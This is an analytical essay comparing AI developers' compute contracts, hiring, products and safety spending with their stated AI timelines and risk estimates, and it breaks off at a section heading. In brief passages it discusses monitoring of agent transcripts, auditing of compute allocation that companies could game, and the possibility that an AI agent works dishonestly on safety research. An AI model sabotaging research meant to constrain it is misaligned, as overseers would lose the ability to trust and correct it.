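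Anthropic's compute contracts for the later years are better evidence of what it expects. Compute and infrastructure took 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). At those ratios, a bill of $117 billion a year would correspond to annual revenue of about $200 billion to $245 billion. The contracts signed so far therefore suit a company whose revenue grows to 2.5 to 3 times its October level by the late 2020s and then stays there. They are far too small for a company that expects a large share of trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, but Anthropic still has time to order more compute for 2029 and 2030.

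The contracts also leave Anthropic far from the ruin that Amodei described. After its November share sale, the company was expected to have roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*. If revenue stopped growing and stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would have about $544 billion to spend through the end of 2030, including its cash. It would owe $452 billion for compute and about $95 billion for other costs, if those stayed at their third-quarter level (excluding a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations). Anthropic could therefore pay almost all of its bills for more than four years without growing.

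If revenue instead fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out in early 2029. Revenue could fall that far if a rival released a much better model, since customers can leave easily. Anthropic's purchases therefore imply that it is confident of keeping roughly its current business. If it still follows the 10th percentile rule, its pessimistic scenario is probably something like zero growth.

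Patel was right that someone with a ten-year timeline could have made these purchases. But so could someone with Amodei's, because a company can believe that geniuses will probably arrive by 2029 and still wait to order the compute that their customers would need. The contracts Anthropic signs in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. If the geniuses still seem close by then and Anthropic hasn't committed to several hundred billion dollars of compute a year for 2030, it will be hard to believe the company expects trillions in revenue.

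### Does a short timeline require that much compute?

Evidence from Anthropic's own models complicates Patel's assumption that a developer expecting powerful AI should want as much compute as possible. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each.

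A training run of that size is cheap for a company like Anthropic. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, it would take about 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The rest of that spending pays for serving customers, running experiments and training other models. Some of Anthropic's models may have cost far more to train. A LessWrong commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones could exceed the limit.

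If algorithms drive progress, a developer can expect genius-level AI soon without buying trillions of dollars of compute to create it, so modest purchases are weak evidence that it expects a long timeline. But Patel was asking mainly about the compute needed to run such systems once they exist. Better algorithms only partly address that, because they make each system cheaper to run but also make it worthwhile to run more of them. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

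Amodei put the emphasis differently in February, when he told Patel that he still held his 2017 view that cleverness and new techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients. He listed raw compute first. The two men may not disagree much, since a better algorithm can get more from the same compute. But the more Amodei believes that compute drives progress, the more his cautious purchases count against his timeline.

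### What the other developers have bought

No other developer has published a schedule of contracts as detailed as Anthropic's, so the comparisons below are much rougher.

| Developer | Capacity in use | Contracts | Plans | Purchases compared with timeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | About $40 billion a year | $900.9 billion to 2045 | More of its own data center capacity | Less than the geniuses' arrival date alone implies, but about right if revenue lags |
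| OpenAI | 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 | No full schedule published | At least 10 gigawatts in 2027 | About as much as its timeline implies |
| Google | A very large fleet, only partly for its AI lab | Sells $121.3 billion of capacity to Anthropic | No separate figure for its AI lab | At least as much as its timeline implies |
| Meta | A very large fleet, only partly for its AI lab | No separate figure for its AI lab | No separate figure for its AI lab | Unclear, because it gives no date |
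| SpaceX | Not comparable | Sells a large amount of capacity to Anthropic | Not comparable | Apparently less than Musk's timeline implies |

OpenAI has bet more heavily on compute than Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The $50 billion exceeds OpenAI's revenue, which was running at just over $40 billion a year in August.

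OpenAI also forecast internally that its capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, it would cost $120 billion to $180 billion a year at Amodei's estimated cost per gigawatt, or roughly three to four and a half times OpenAI's August revenue. Spending on this scale makes sense for a company that expects an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because running many copies would take a lot of compute. But the forecast doesn't commit OpenAI to that capacity, and OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware, so it could end up with much less.

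OpenAI has told investors that it has far more compute than Anthropic. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* argues that Altman increasingly looks right and that Anthropic will suffer for underestimating demand. Demand in 2026 supports that view, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI's revenue this year while spending less on compute, so buying more didn't make OpenAI the larger business. One year of strong demand also can't show that OpenAI was wise to buy more, because the danger Amodei described was a year in which demand fell short.

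Google and Meta are harder to judge because they would need enormous data centers for advertising, search and social media even if AI stopped improving. Google also rents capacity to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that Google's and Meta's AI labs get only part of their companies' compute. In 2025, Hassabis estimated that human-level AI was five to ten years away. That timeline doesn't require unusual purchases today, but Google is making very large ones anyway. Google profits from Anthropic's growth as both a supplier and a shareholder, so renting compute to this rival isn't evidence that it doubts its own lab. Zuckerberg's statement that superintelligence is "in sight" is consistent with almost any budget.

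SpaceX shows the clearest mismatch. Anthropic's October prospectus lists at least $389.9 billion in commitments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, including $114.5 billion to Google. If Amazon's and Microsoft's shares were the same as in November, about $120 billion is for SpaceX. Yet Musk has said that AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2027 at the latest. If he believed that SpaceX's own AI would be among the first to get there, the company should want to keep the capacity it is renting to Anthropic, because running such an AI would presumably earn far more than the rent.

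SpaceX may have good reasons to sell. It may need the money to build newer data centers, even after raising $75 billion in a share sale in June, or it may have more capacity than customers of its Grok chatbot can use. Musk could also believe his date but expect somebody else to build the AI. That would make the deal consistent with his forecast, but it would suggest he doesn't have much confidence in xAI.

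## Do their hiring and products match their timelines?

Skeptics argue that a company expecting AI to take over its work within a few years wouldn't hire thousands of people, sell advertising or build shopping features. Patel made a similar argument about data centers. The essay that calls such inferences a fallacy attributes them to the general public, and to people who no longer believe what technology executives say and so watch what they do. It concedes that this distrust has a basis, since Musk has been promising self-driving cars for about ten years.

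### Who are the developers hiring?

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that in 2023 Anthropic's staff grew from 85 to 300 and OpenAI's from 375 to 770. By June 2026 Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, though this is a short item on a news-digest site and the figure may not be exact. Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue was similar to Anthropic's.

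FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks job advertisements, counted 749 open jobs across 33 teams at OpenAI on August 21, 2026, almost as many as the company had employees in late 2023. Several of the software engineering advertisements had been up for more than two years, so OpenAI may be using them to collect applications continuously rather than to fill urgent vacancies. Google and Meta publish headcounts for the whole company, which are a poor guide to their AI labs, and most of SpaceX's employees don't work on AI.

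Many of OpenAI's prominent hires work in sales or marketing. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists the marketing chief of a business software company and the head of Google Cloud's partner programs, alongside a leading AI researcher from Meta. In August OpenAI appointed its second chief revenue officer in less than a year. By then its new advertising business was contributing to revenue growth, along with subscriptions and programming tools, according to 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). In December OpenAI reportedly told employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

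These companies are still hiring, but Anthropic's spending on staff has probably grown much more slowly than its spending on compute. Its staff grew about 17-fold between late 2023 and June 2026. Over roughly the same period, its total compute spending grew about 90-fold, and its compute spending per employee rose from $1.4 million to about $8 million. Most of that compute serves customers, so the increase per employee doesn't show that machines are replacing Anthropic's staff.

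### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). Claude did most of the rating, so the result depends partly on how well Claude judges its own contribution. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. A few months of data is weak support for that extrapolation, because the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

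METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, has since spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic is improving its models. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. It concluded that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

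METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic, so the finding deserves considerable weight even though the public evidence for it is incomplete.

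Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the work that researchers do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows as before, then:

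*Increase in research work* = (*increase in the pace of algorithmic progress*)²

This gives an increase of 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, but such staff estimates are unreliable. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

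Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If so, its hiring isn't a substitute for automation that failed to arrive.

Anthropic was also less certain in private than in public. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling and considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that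 threshold.

OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily too. 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents' work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. At that rate, the median researcher would use more than $150,000 of agents' work in a year of 250 working days. But OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a model.

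### Products as a cheap hedge

The fallacy essay replies to the skeptics, in part, that ordinary products are insurance. A developer that thinks superintelligence is probably close may still want a business in case progress stalls, or in case superintelligence arrives but competition makes it so cheap to buy that whoever built it earns little profit.

This insurance can be cheap. The essay's hypothetical example is a couple of hundred engineers building advertising and health features for ChatGPT. If each costs $1 million a year (an illustrative figure), 200 engineers cost $200 million, or 0.4% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Even someone who thought slow progress was only 10% likely would probably pay that.

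This explanation fails if the side business gets too big. If OpenAI moved its best researchers from the automated researcher to shopping, or gave shopping a large share of its scarce compute, it would be delaying what it says it expects. A product that loses money until the 2030s would also be hard to defend as a hedge if OpenAI believes its own date of March 2028. Advertising fits the explanation well because it brings in money soon. The reported instruction to concentrate on revenue is a bigger problem for the explanation if it applies to researchers as well as to the people who already build and sell products.

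### Revenue for investors

Developers also need money from people who don't share their timelines. The essay argues that most investors look at revenue instead of capabilities, so a company that wants to build superintelligence has to pitch them something more familiar, such as a cut of online sales. The company then has to deliver the revenue it promised.

This fits OpenAI well, because its planned compute spending in 2026 exceeds its revenue. It also submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June, and a company preparing to sell shares wants good sales figures. The instruction to put revenue ahead of new users fits a short timeline, since the return on new users comes over many years. But it fits an ordinary company preparing for a share sale just as well, so we can't infer from it whether OpenAI is acting on a short timeline.

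If developers launch minor products only because they need investors' money, a developer with plenty of cash should lose interest in them. Anthropic will be a useful test. Mowshowitz calculated in October that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, even before its share sale. It doesn't urgently need to impress investors with a new line of business, though it does need sales to pay for the compute it has ordered. If it launches many small products that earn little and use up compute, the need for investors' money won't explain them.

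One weakness of the essay's replies is that they could excuse almost any product. But its author fairly complains that some skeptics treat both hiring and cost-cutting as signs that AI doesn't work.

### Why hire people whose work AI will soon do?

People may become more valuable as AI takes over most of a job. At Anthropic, Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process:

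*Overall speed-up* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI can do and *s* is how many times faster AI does it. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster, and the part left to people takes up 71% of the time.

If the company then doubles the staff on that part and they finish it in half the time, the whole job speeds up by another 56%. Before AI, doubling the same staff would have sped it up by only 11%. The company now has more reason to hire reviewers than before, even if it expects to need none once AI can review its own work. Hiring could therefore keep rising until shortly before full automation and then collapse.

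This argument covers only the jobs that AI can't yet do. Since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, hiring many programmers mainly to write routine code would be evidence against the argument, while hiring reviewers, research leaders or salespeople would not. We can't settle the matter from a total of 5,000 employees because it doesn't separate these jobs.

The list of jobs that need people may also be getting shorter. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June report on automating research, compares models with people at choosing the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to the news site gentic.news. Picking the next step is easier than deciding which problems are worth working on, which Anthropic still considered a human strength. But if models soon do that better too, the need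 for people will be a much weaker reason to hire researchers.

Anthropic considers it likely that companies of 100 people will do the work of 10,000 or more. At that ratio, Anthropic could do its current work with 50 people, or keep all 5,000 and try to do the work of 500,000. Its headcount therefore depends on how much work it wants done as well as on the forecast, and a company in a race may want as much as it can get.

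### How much does hiring reveal, compared with compute?

Hiring is weak evidence of what a company expects years from now, because a new employee pays off quickly. Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 to recruit and $1 million a year to employ, spends three months learning the job, and then does work worth $2 million a year. The company breaks even after nine months. Amodei gives a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses" within three years. If that chance is spread evenly over the three years, there is only a 12.5% chance that it arrives in the first nine months. OpenAI's date for an automated researcher is about 15 months away, so even an engineer who joins this month and becomes unnecessary on that date would be worth hiring.

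Continued hiring is evidence only that a developer doesn't expect AI to replace most staff within about a year. It barely distinguishes a three-year timeline from a ten-year one. Suppose a fast-growing developer with a ten-year timeline would keep hiring 98% of the time, and one with a three-year timeline 90% of the time. If an outsider initially thought the two timelines equally likely, seeing the company hire should lower their probability for the shorter one only from 50% to 48%.

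A hiring freeze would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance of the shorter timeline from 50% to 83% under the same assumptions. The outsider would first have to rule out a shortage of money, since struggling companies also stop hiring. If a developer stopped recruiting engineers while its revenue and compute kept growing rapidly, the freeze would be hard to explain without automation.

Compute spending is better evidence than hiring because it is larger and commits Anthropic for longer. At an illustrative $1 million each, 5,000 employees cost Anthropic $5 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion for compute. Anthropic can also stop hiring next month, but it must pay for much of the computing capacity it has ordered even if that capacity is never used. It therefore has to forecast demand years ahead when it signs those contracts, but little more than a year ahead when it makes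 a job offer.

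## Does their safety spending match their risk estimates?

A developer that expects a serious risk within a few years should be funding safety research now, because the research has to be done before the danger arrives. Safety spending is the money, staff and compute that a developer devotes to making models safe rather than more capable. How much is enough depends on the size of the risk and on how far extra spending would reduce it.

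### What Anthropic counted

The most specific figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety accounted for about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20. The share was about 12% when counting only research carried out by AI.

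Anthropic calls the 6% figure conservative because it excludes research that improves both safety and capabilities, such as work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. It also excludes the compute used to run Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse.

Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so a share of compute is a poor measure of total effort. Someone studying the inner workings of a finished model may need only a few chips for weeks, while a training run uses thousands. A company could devote 6% of its research compute but a much larger share of its researchers to safety. A single week is also a small sample, since a big training run that week would have lowered the share.

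Six percent is still a lot of money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers account for at most 27–38% of its compute spending. If the rest goes to research and safety kept its July share of 6% all year, Anthropic would spend $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion on compute for safety, or about 4% of the $40 billion a year it spends on compute. The true amount could be lower, because some of the remaining compute probably serves people who use Claude for free.

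For the models that Anthropic had at the time, this may have been plenty. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models of July 15, the middle of the week that Anthropic measured. But Amodei's estimate of 10–25% and Hubinger's of more than 10% are mostly about models that don't exist yet, and research on those models has to start before they exist.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike.

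Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team less than a year after promising it the compute. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20%. Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar research, and other teams at OpenAI continued to study alignment.

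The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and OpenAI has bought far more since. If its compute tripled every year, as its spending did between 2025 and 2026, then 20% of the 2023 amount would be 0.7% of its compute by 2026. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get the 20% every year or spread over four years, or whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received, so outsiders couldn't check the pledge without guessing what it meant.

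### Staff, grants and the other developers

Numbers for safety staff are scarcer and older. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had worked on the long-term safety of AGI, and that departures had left about 16. Thirty people would have been about 4% of the 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023. The headcount is one former employee's estimate, and it leaves out staff who work on the safety of current products.

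Developers also fund safety research outside their own companies. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several charities, announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety researchers. Two months later, OpenAI launched $10 million of grants in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. A university group can do a lot with a share of either sum, but $10 million would cover less than two hours of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

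Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are harder to judge because their parent companies' accounts also cover other businesses, from advertising to rockets. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers use, including these three, but it counts research, training and inference (running finished models), and its totals don't separate out safety work. Gan needed figures for how a real developer divides its compute and took them from Anthropic.

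Anthropic encouraged other developers to release comparable figures, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026). It concedes that comparisons would need common methods and independent checks. Without those, a developer that counted every project with some safety benefit could report 20% while doing less safety work than Anthropic does with 6%.

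### What would a 10% risk justify?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out a sensible budget for a whole society in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP through reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least that high.

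In Jones's model, money spent on safety can't be consumed today, but it raises the chance of surviving to enjoy the future. Society should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much for safety as it would be for consumption. In simplified form, that happens when:

*Safety spending* ÷ *consumption* = *effectiveness* × *risk* × *value of surviving*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the remaining yearly chance of catastrophe. The value of surviving is measured in years of consumption, and 100 is a reasonable round number for it because US regulators value preventing a death at around $10 million, more than 100 times the average yearly income.

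A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. If raising spending by 1% cuts the risk by 0.01%, society should spend 0.01 × 0.01 × 100, or 1% of what it consumes. If the same increase cuts the risk by 0.1%, it should spend 10%. A tenfold difference in effectiveness changes the result as much as a tenfold difference in the risk, and researchers know even less about effectiveness than about the risk.

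Jones concludes that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also reports his 1% figure. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, far more than Anthropic spends on compute. But the figure is for a whole country, so it doesn't imply that one company should spend that much. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

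*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at a much larger number. Even at the very low risk suggested by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the danger. The paper calls current underinvestment in safety "colossal". However, it assumes the payments would remove the risk completely, which nobody can guarantee. That figure is the most the planner would pay for perfect safety, so it can't serve as a budget for research that might not work.

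### What is it worth to the company?

A company that counted only its shareholders' money would put a much smaller value on reducing the risk. Fudan University researchers note that Anthropic reportedly filed for its share sale at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. For a firm worth $1 trillion, cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth $10 billion.

| Who counts the loss | What they would lose | Value of removing one percentage point |
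| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders | The company, worth $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| The world, counting one year of output | About $120 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| The world, at $1 million a life | About $8,200 trillion | $82 trillion |

The value to everyone else is at least 120 times the value to shareholders, even though the last row uses a value per life only a tenth of the American figure. Companies discount harm to others for the same reasons as chemical plants and oil producers, so an ordinary firm would use the first row.

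Yet even on the first row's figures, Anthropic could justify spending more than it seems to. Doubling its safety compute for three years would cost an extra $1.6 billion a year, or $4.8 billion in total. Shareholders would gain if this lowered the risk of total loss by about half a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.5%. If the compute would otherwise have served customers, Amodei's simplified figures imply three times that cost in lost revenue, and the risk would have to fall to about 8.6%. For the world, counting only one year of output, the $4.8 billion would be a good investment if it lowered the risk by one chance in 25,000.

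Anthropic gains less from extra safety spending if much of the danger comes from rivals' models. If its own models made up a quarter of a 10% risk, and rivals ignored its research, doubling its safety spending would have to cut the danger from its own models by a fifth to lower the total risk by half a percentage point. Anthropic can improve its chances of achieving that reduction by publishing its methods, and it has a commercial reason to publish any that prevent accidents harmful to the whole industry.

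Anthropic can't rely on the shareholders' calculation anyway, because it has promised to consider everyone's interests. Its charter commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* lists first the goal that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". A company with that goal should be willing to pay for risk reductions far too small to interest its shareholders.

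### How much safety could more compute buy?

Gan's model examines what a developer gains by giving safety research a larger share of its compute, a question Jones's model leaves open. The developer starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In the model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, and there is a 75% chance that people lose control of it along the way. Gan took the risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't offer them as estimates.

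Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger from then on:

*Danger* = *danger without safety knowledge* × *e*^(−*S*)

At the starting share, *S* grows by 0.086 a month. A bigger share speeds this up by the following multiple:

*Speed of learning* = ½ + ½ × √(*safety share* ÷ 5%)

The first half is what a developer learns without any dedicated compute, for instance by watching how its released models behave. The square root means that each extra chip adds less learning than the one before. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about 21%, and tripling it to 15% speeds it up by about 37%. But knowledge accumulates, so tripling the share leaves the danger at the end of the 18 months 43% lower than it would have been at 5%.

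A regulator in the model wants to minimize the risk while limiting what customers lose. Gan allows them to lose 11.5% of the service they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. That is enough for a constant safety share of nearly 15%. It is better to use more of the compute early, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. With that timing, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%.

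Taking the compute from capability research would also slow development, but halving research's share delays the finish by only about four months because the developer's total compute keeps growing. In Gan's main case, taking compute from customers does less harm, since slower research also makes them wait for better models and for the compute that research frees once it is finished. The reverse is true for a developer that puts more than 64% of its compute into research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so for Anthropic, taking compute from capability research would do less harm.

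| | Safety's share of research compute | Safety's share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | 6% | About 4% |
| Gan's starting point | 9% | 5% |
| Gan's larger share, with customers paying | 23% | 15% |

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a larger share than any in the table.

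The 15% share follows from a limit Gan chose on how much service customers can lose, so it isn't an estimate of the right share. The benefits also depend on a guess that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research is less productive than that, extra safety compute would reduce the risk by less. The model has a single developer that obeys a regulator, and it represents rivals only through a 12-month limit on delays. Its most useful result for judging a real budget is that a developer will have missed the period when it could learn while giving up the least if it waits until its models become dangerous to raise its safety share.

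### Is money what safety research lacks?

Developers could reply that they already fund every good idea. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If nobody knows what to try, a bigger budget may mostly pay for weaker projects. Good safety researchers are also rare, and hiring one away from another developer doesn't increase the total number.

There is some support for this in how AI research works generally. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses nearly the same model as Cotra, but gives researchers' work slightly more weight than compute:

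*Progress* = *work*^0.55 × *compute*^0.45

If safety research works the same way, doubling its compute without adding researchers speeds it up by 37%. Doubling its pace with compute alone would take almost five times as much compute. So extra money still helps considerably when talent is scarce, though less than it otherwise would.

Compute can now also do some of the researchers' work. The Next Web describes an April 2026 project in which Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety problem. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared their findings, and closed 97% of the performance gap the project targeted. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour. At that price, $1.6 billion would buy about 71 million hours of agents' work.

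One success doesn't show that agents could use all those hours well. The agents' problem had a score, so they could tell when an idea had worked. Much of alignment has no such score. For example, nobody can yet run a test showing that a future superintelligence will be safe. An agent might also work badly or dishonestly on research meant to constrain AI, and people would then have to check its work. Still, safety's share of the research that AI carries out at Anthropic is already twice its share of research compute overall, which suggests that the company's safety researchers have found uses for agents.

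Some safety work needs no new ideas. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' activity each week for further review, and that people review about 50 of them. That is one full-time job if a person can read ten a day. Twenty people could read 1,000 a week, and at an illustrative $1 million each they would cost $20 million a year. The system sends people the most worrying transcripts first, so the next 950 may be mostly false alarms. But reading a random sample of them would show whether the system was ranking them correctly, and neither a lack of money nor a lack of exceptional researchers prevents Anthropic from doing that.

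A developer that believes ideas are the bottleneck should also spend on what produces them, such as grants, training for new researchers and access to its models for outsiders. The talent objection therefore explains why a 10% risk doesn't lead a company to spend 10% or 50% of its budget on safety, but it is a weak defense of 6% from a company whose chief executive puts the danger at 10–25%. Anthropic's true share might be a good deal higher if dual-purpose research is counted. If the share isn't much higher, the spending fits Amodei's estimate only if Anthropic expects additional spending on safety research to achieve very little, and the company's own experiment with agents suggests otherwise.

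Measuring what safety research achieves would help more here than measuring the resources it receives. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. If a developer's safety work kept pace with its capabilities work on 6% of its research compute, the developer would have a good answer to critics of its safety spending.

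### Publishing and auditing the shares

Outsiders could at least check compute figures. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research in its September post (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside it and monitor these figures.

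Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out in November how every developer could do this:

1. The company logs everything its chips do, recording who started each job, on which chips, for how long, and with what code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the log names the agent.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgment. Any job that improves capabilities at all counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety.
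3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports in documents that carry a penalty for lying. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California already requires and moving later to financial disclosures. A chief executive who was legally liable for the numbers would have a strong reason to check them.

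Their illustrative company gives 64% of its compute to capability research, 4% to other research, mainly safety, and 19% to customers. That makes safety about 6% of research compute, the same share as Anthropic's. They aim to slow AI down by capping capability research, which would free compute that the developer could move to customers and safety. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example in which customers get 51% and safety research gets 11%. They add that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

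Sorting work into safety and capabilities is the weakest step, because a developer that wants to look careful can relabel its work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but would give the company no credit for moving compute to safety. They propose a narrower definition that still counts doubtful cases as capabilities, because they argue that mislabeling safety work as capabilities does less harm than the reverse. Anthropic was similarly strict when it left dual-purpose research out of its safety count.

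A company could also run secret projects on chips that the auditor doesn't know about. For this reason, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that auditors have to verify the company's total compute as well as how the company divides it.

Dean and Larsen think that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to deceive them. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than all that Anthropic appears to spend on safety research. Auditors could then catch a developer that promised to limit capability research to 20% of its compute but used 40%, but they couldn't reliably tell whether it used 4% or 8% for safety.

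## Do they slow down when their own warnings call for it?

Developers can also act on their warnings by slowing down. A promise to pause combines a forecast with a commitment to stop if the company's models reach a certain level before its safeguards are ready. The company gives up nothing by making the promise. Keeping it becomes hard only when that condition is close to being met, so what the company does then is good evidence of how seriously it took the forecast.

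### Anthropic's promise to pause

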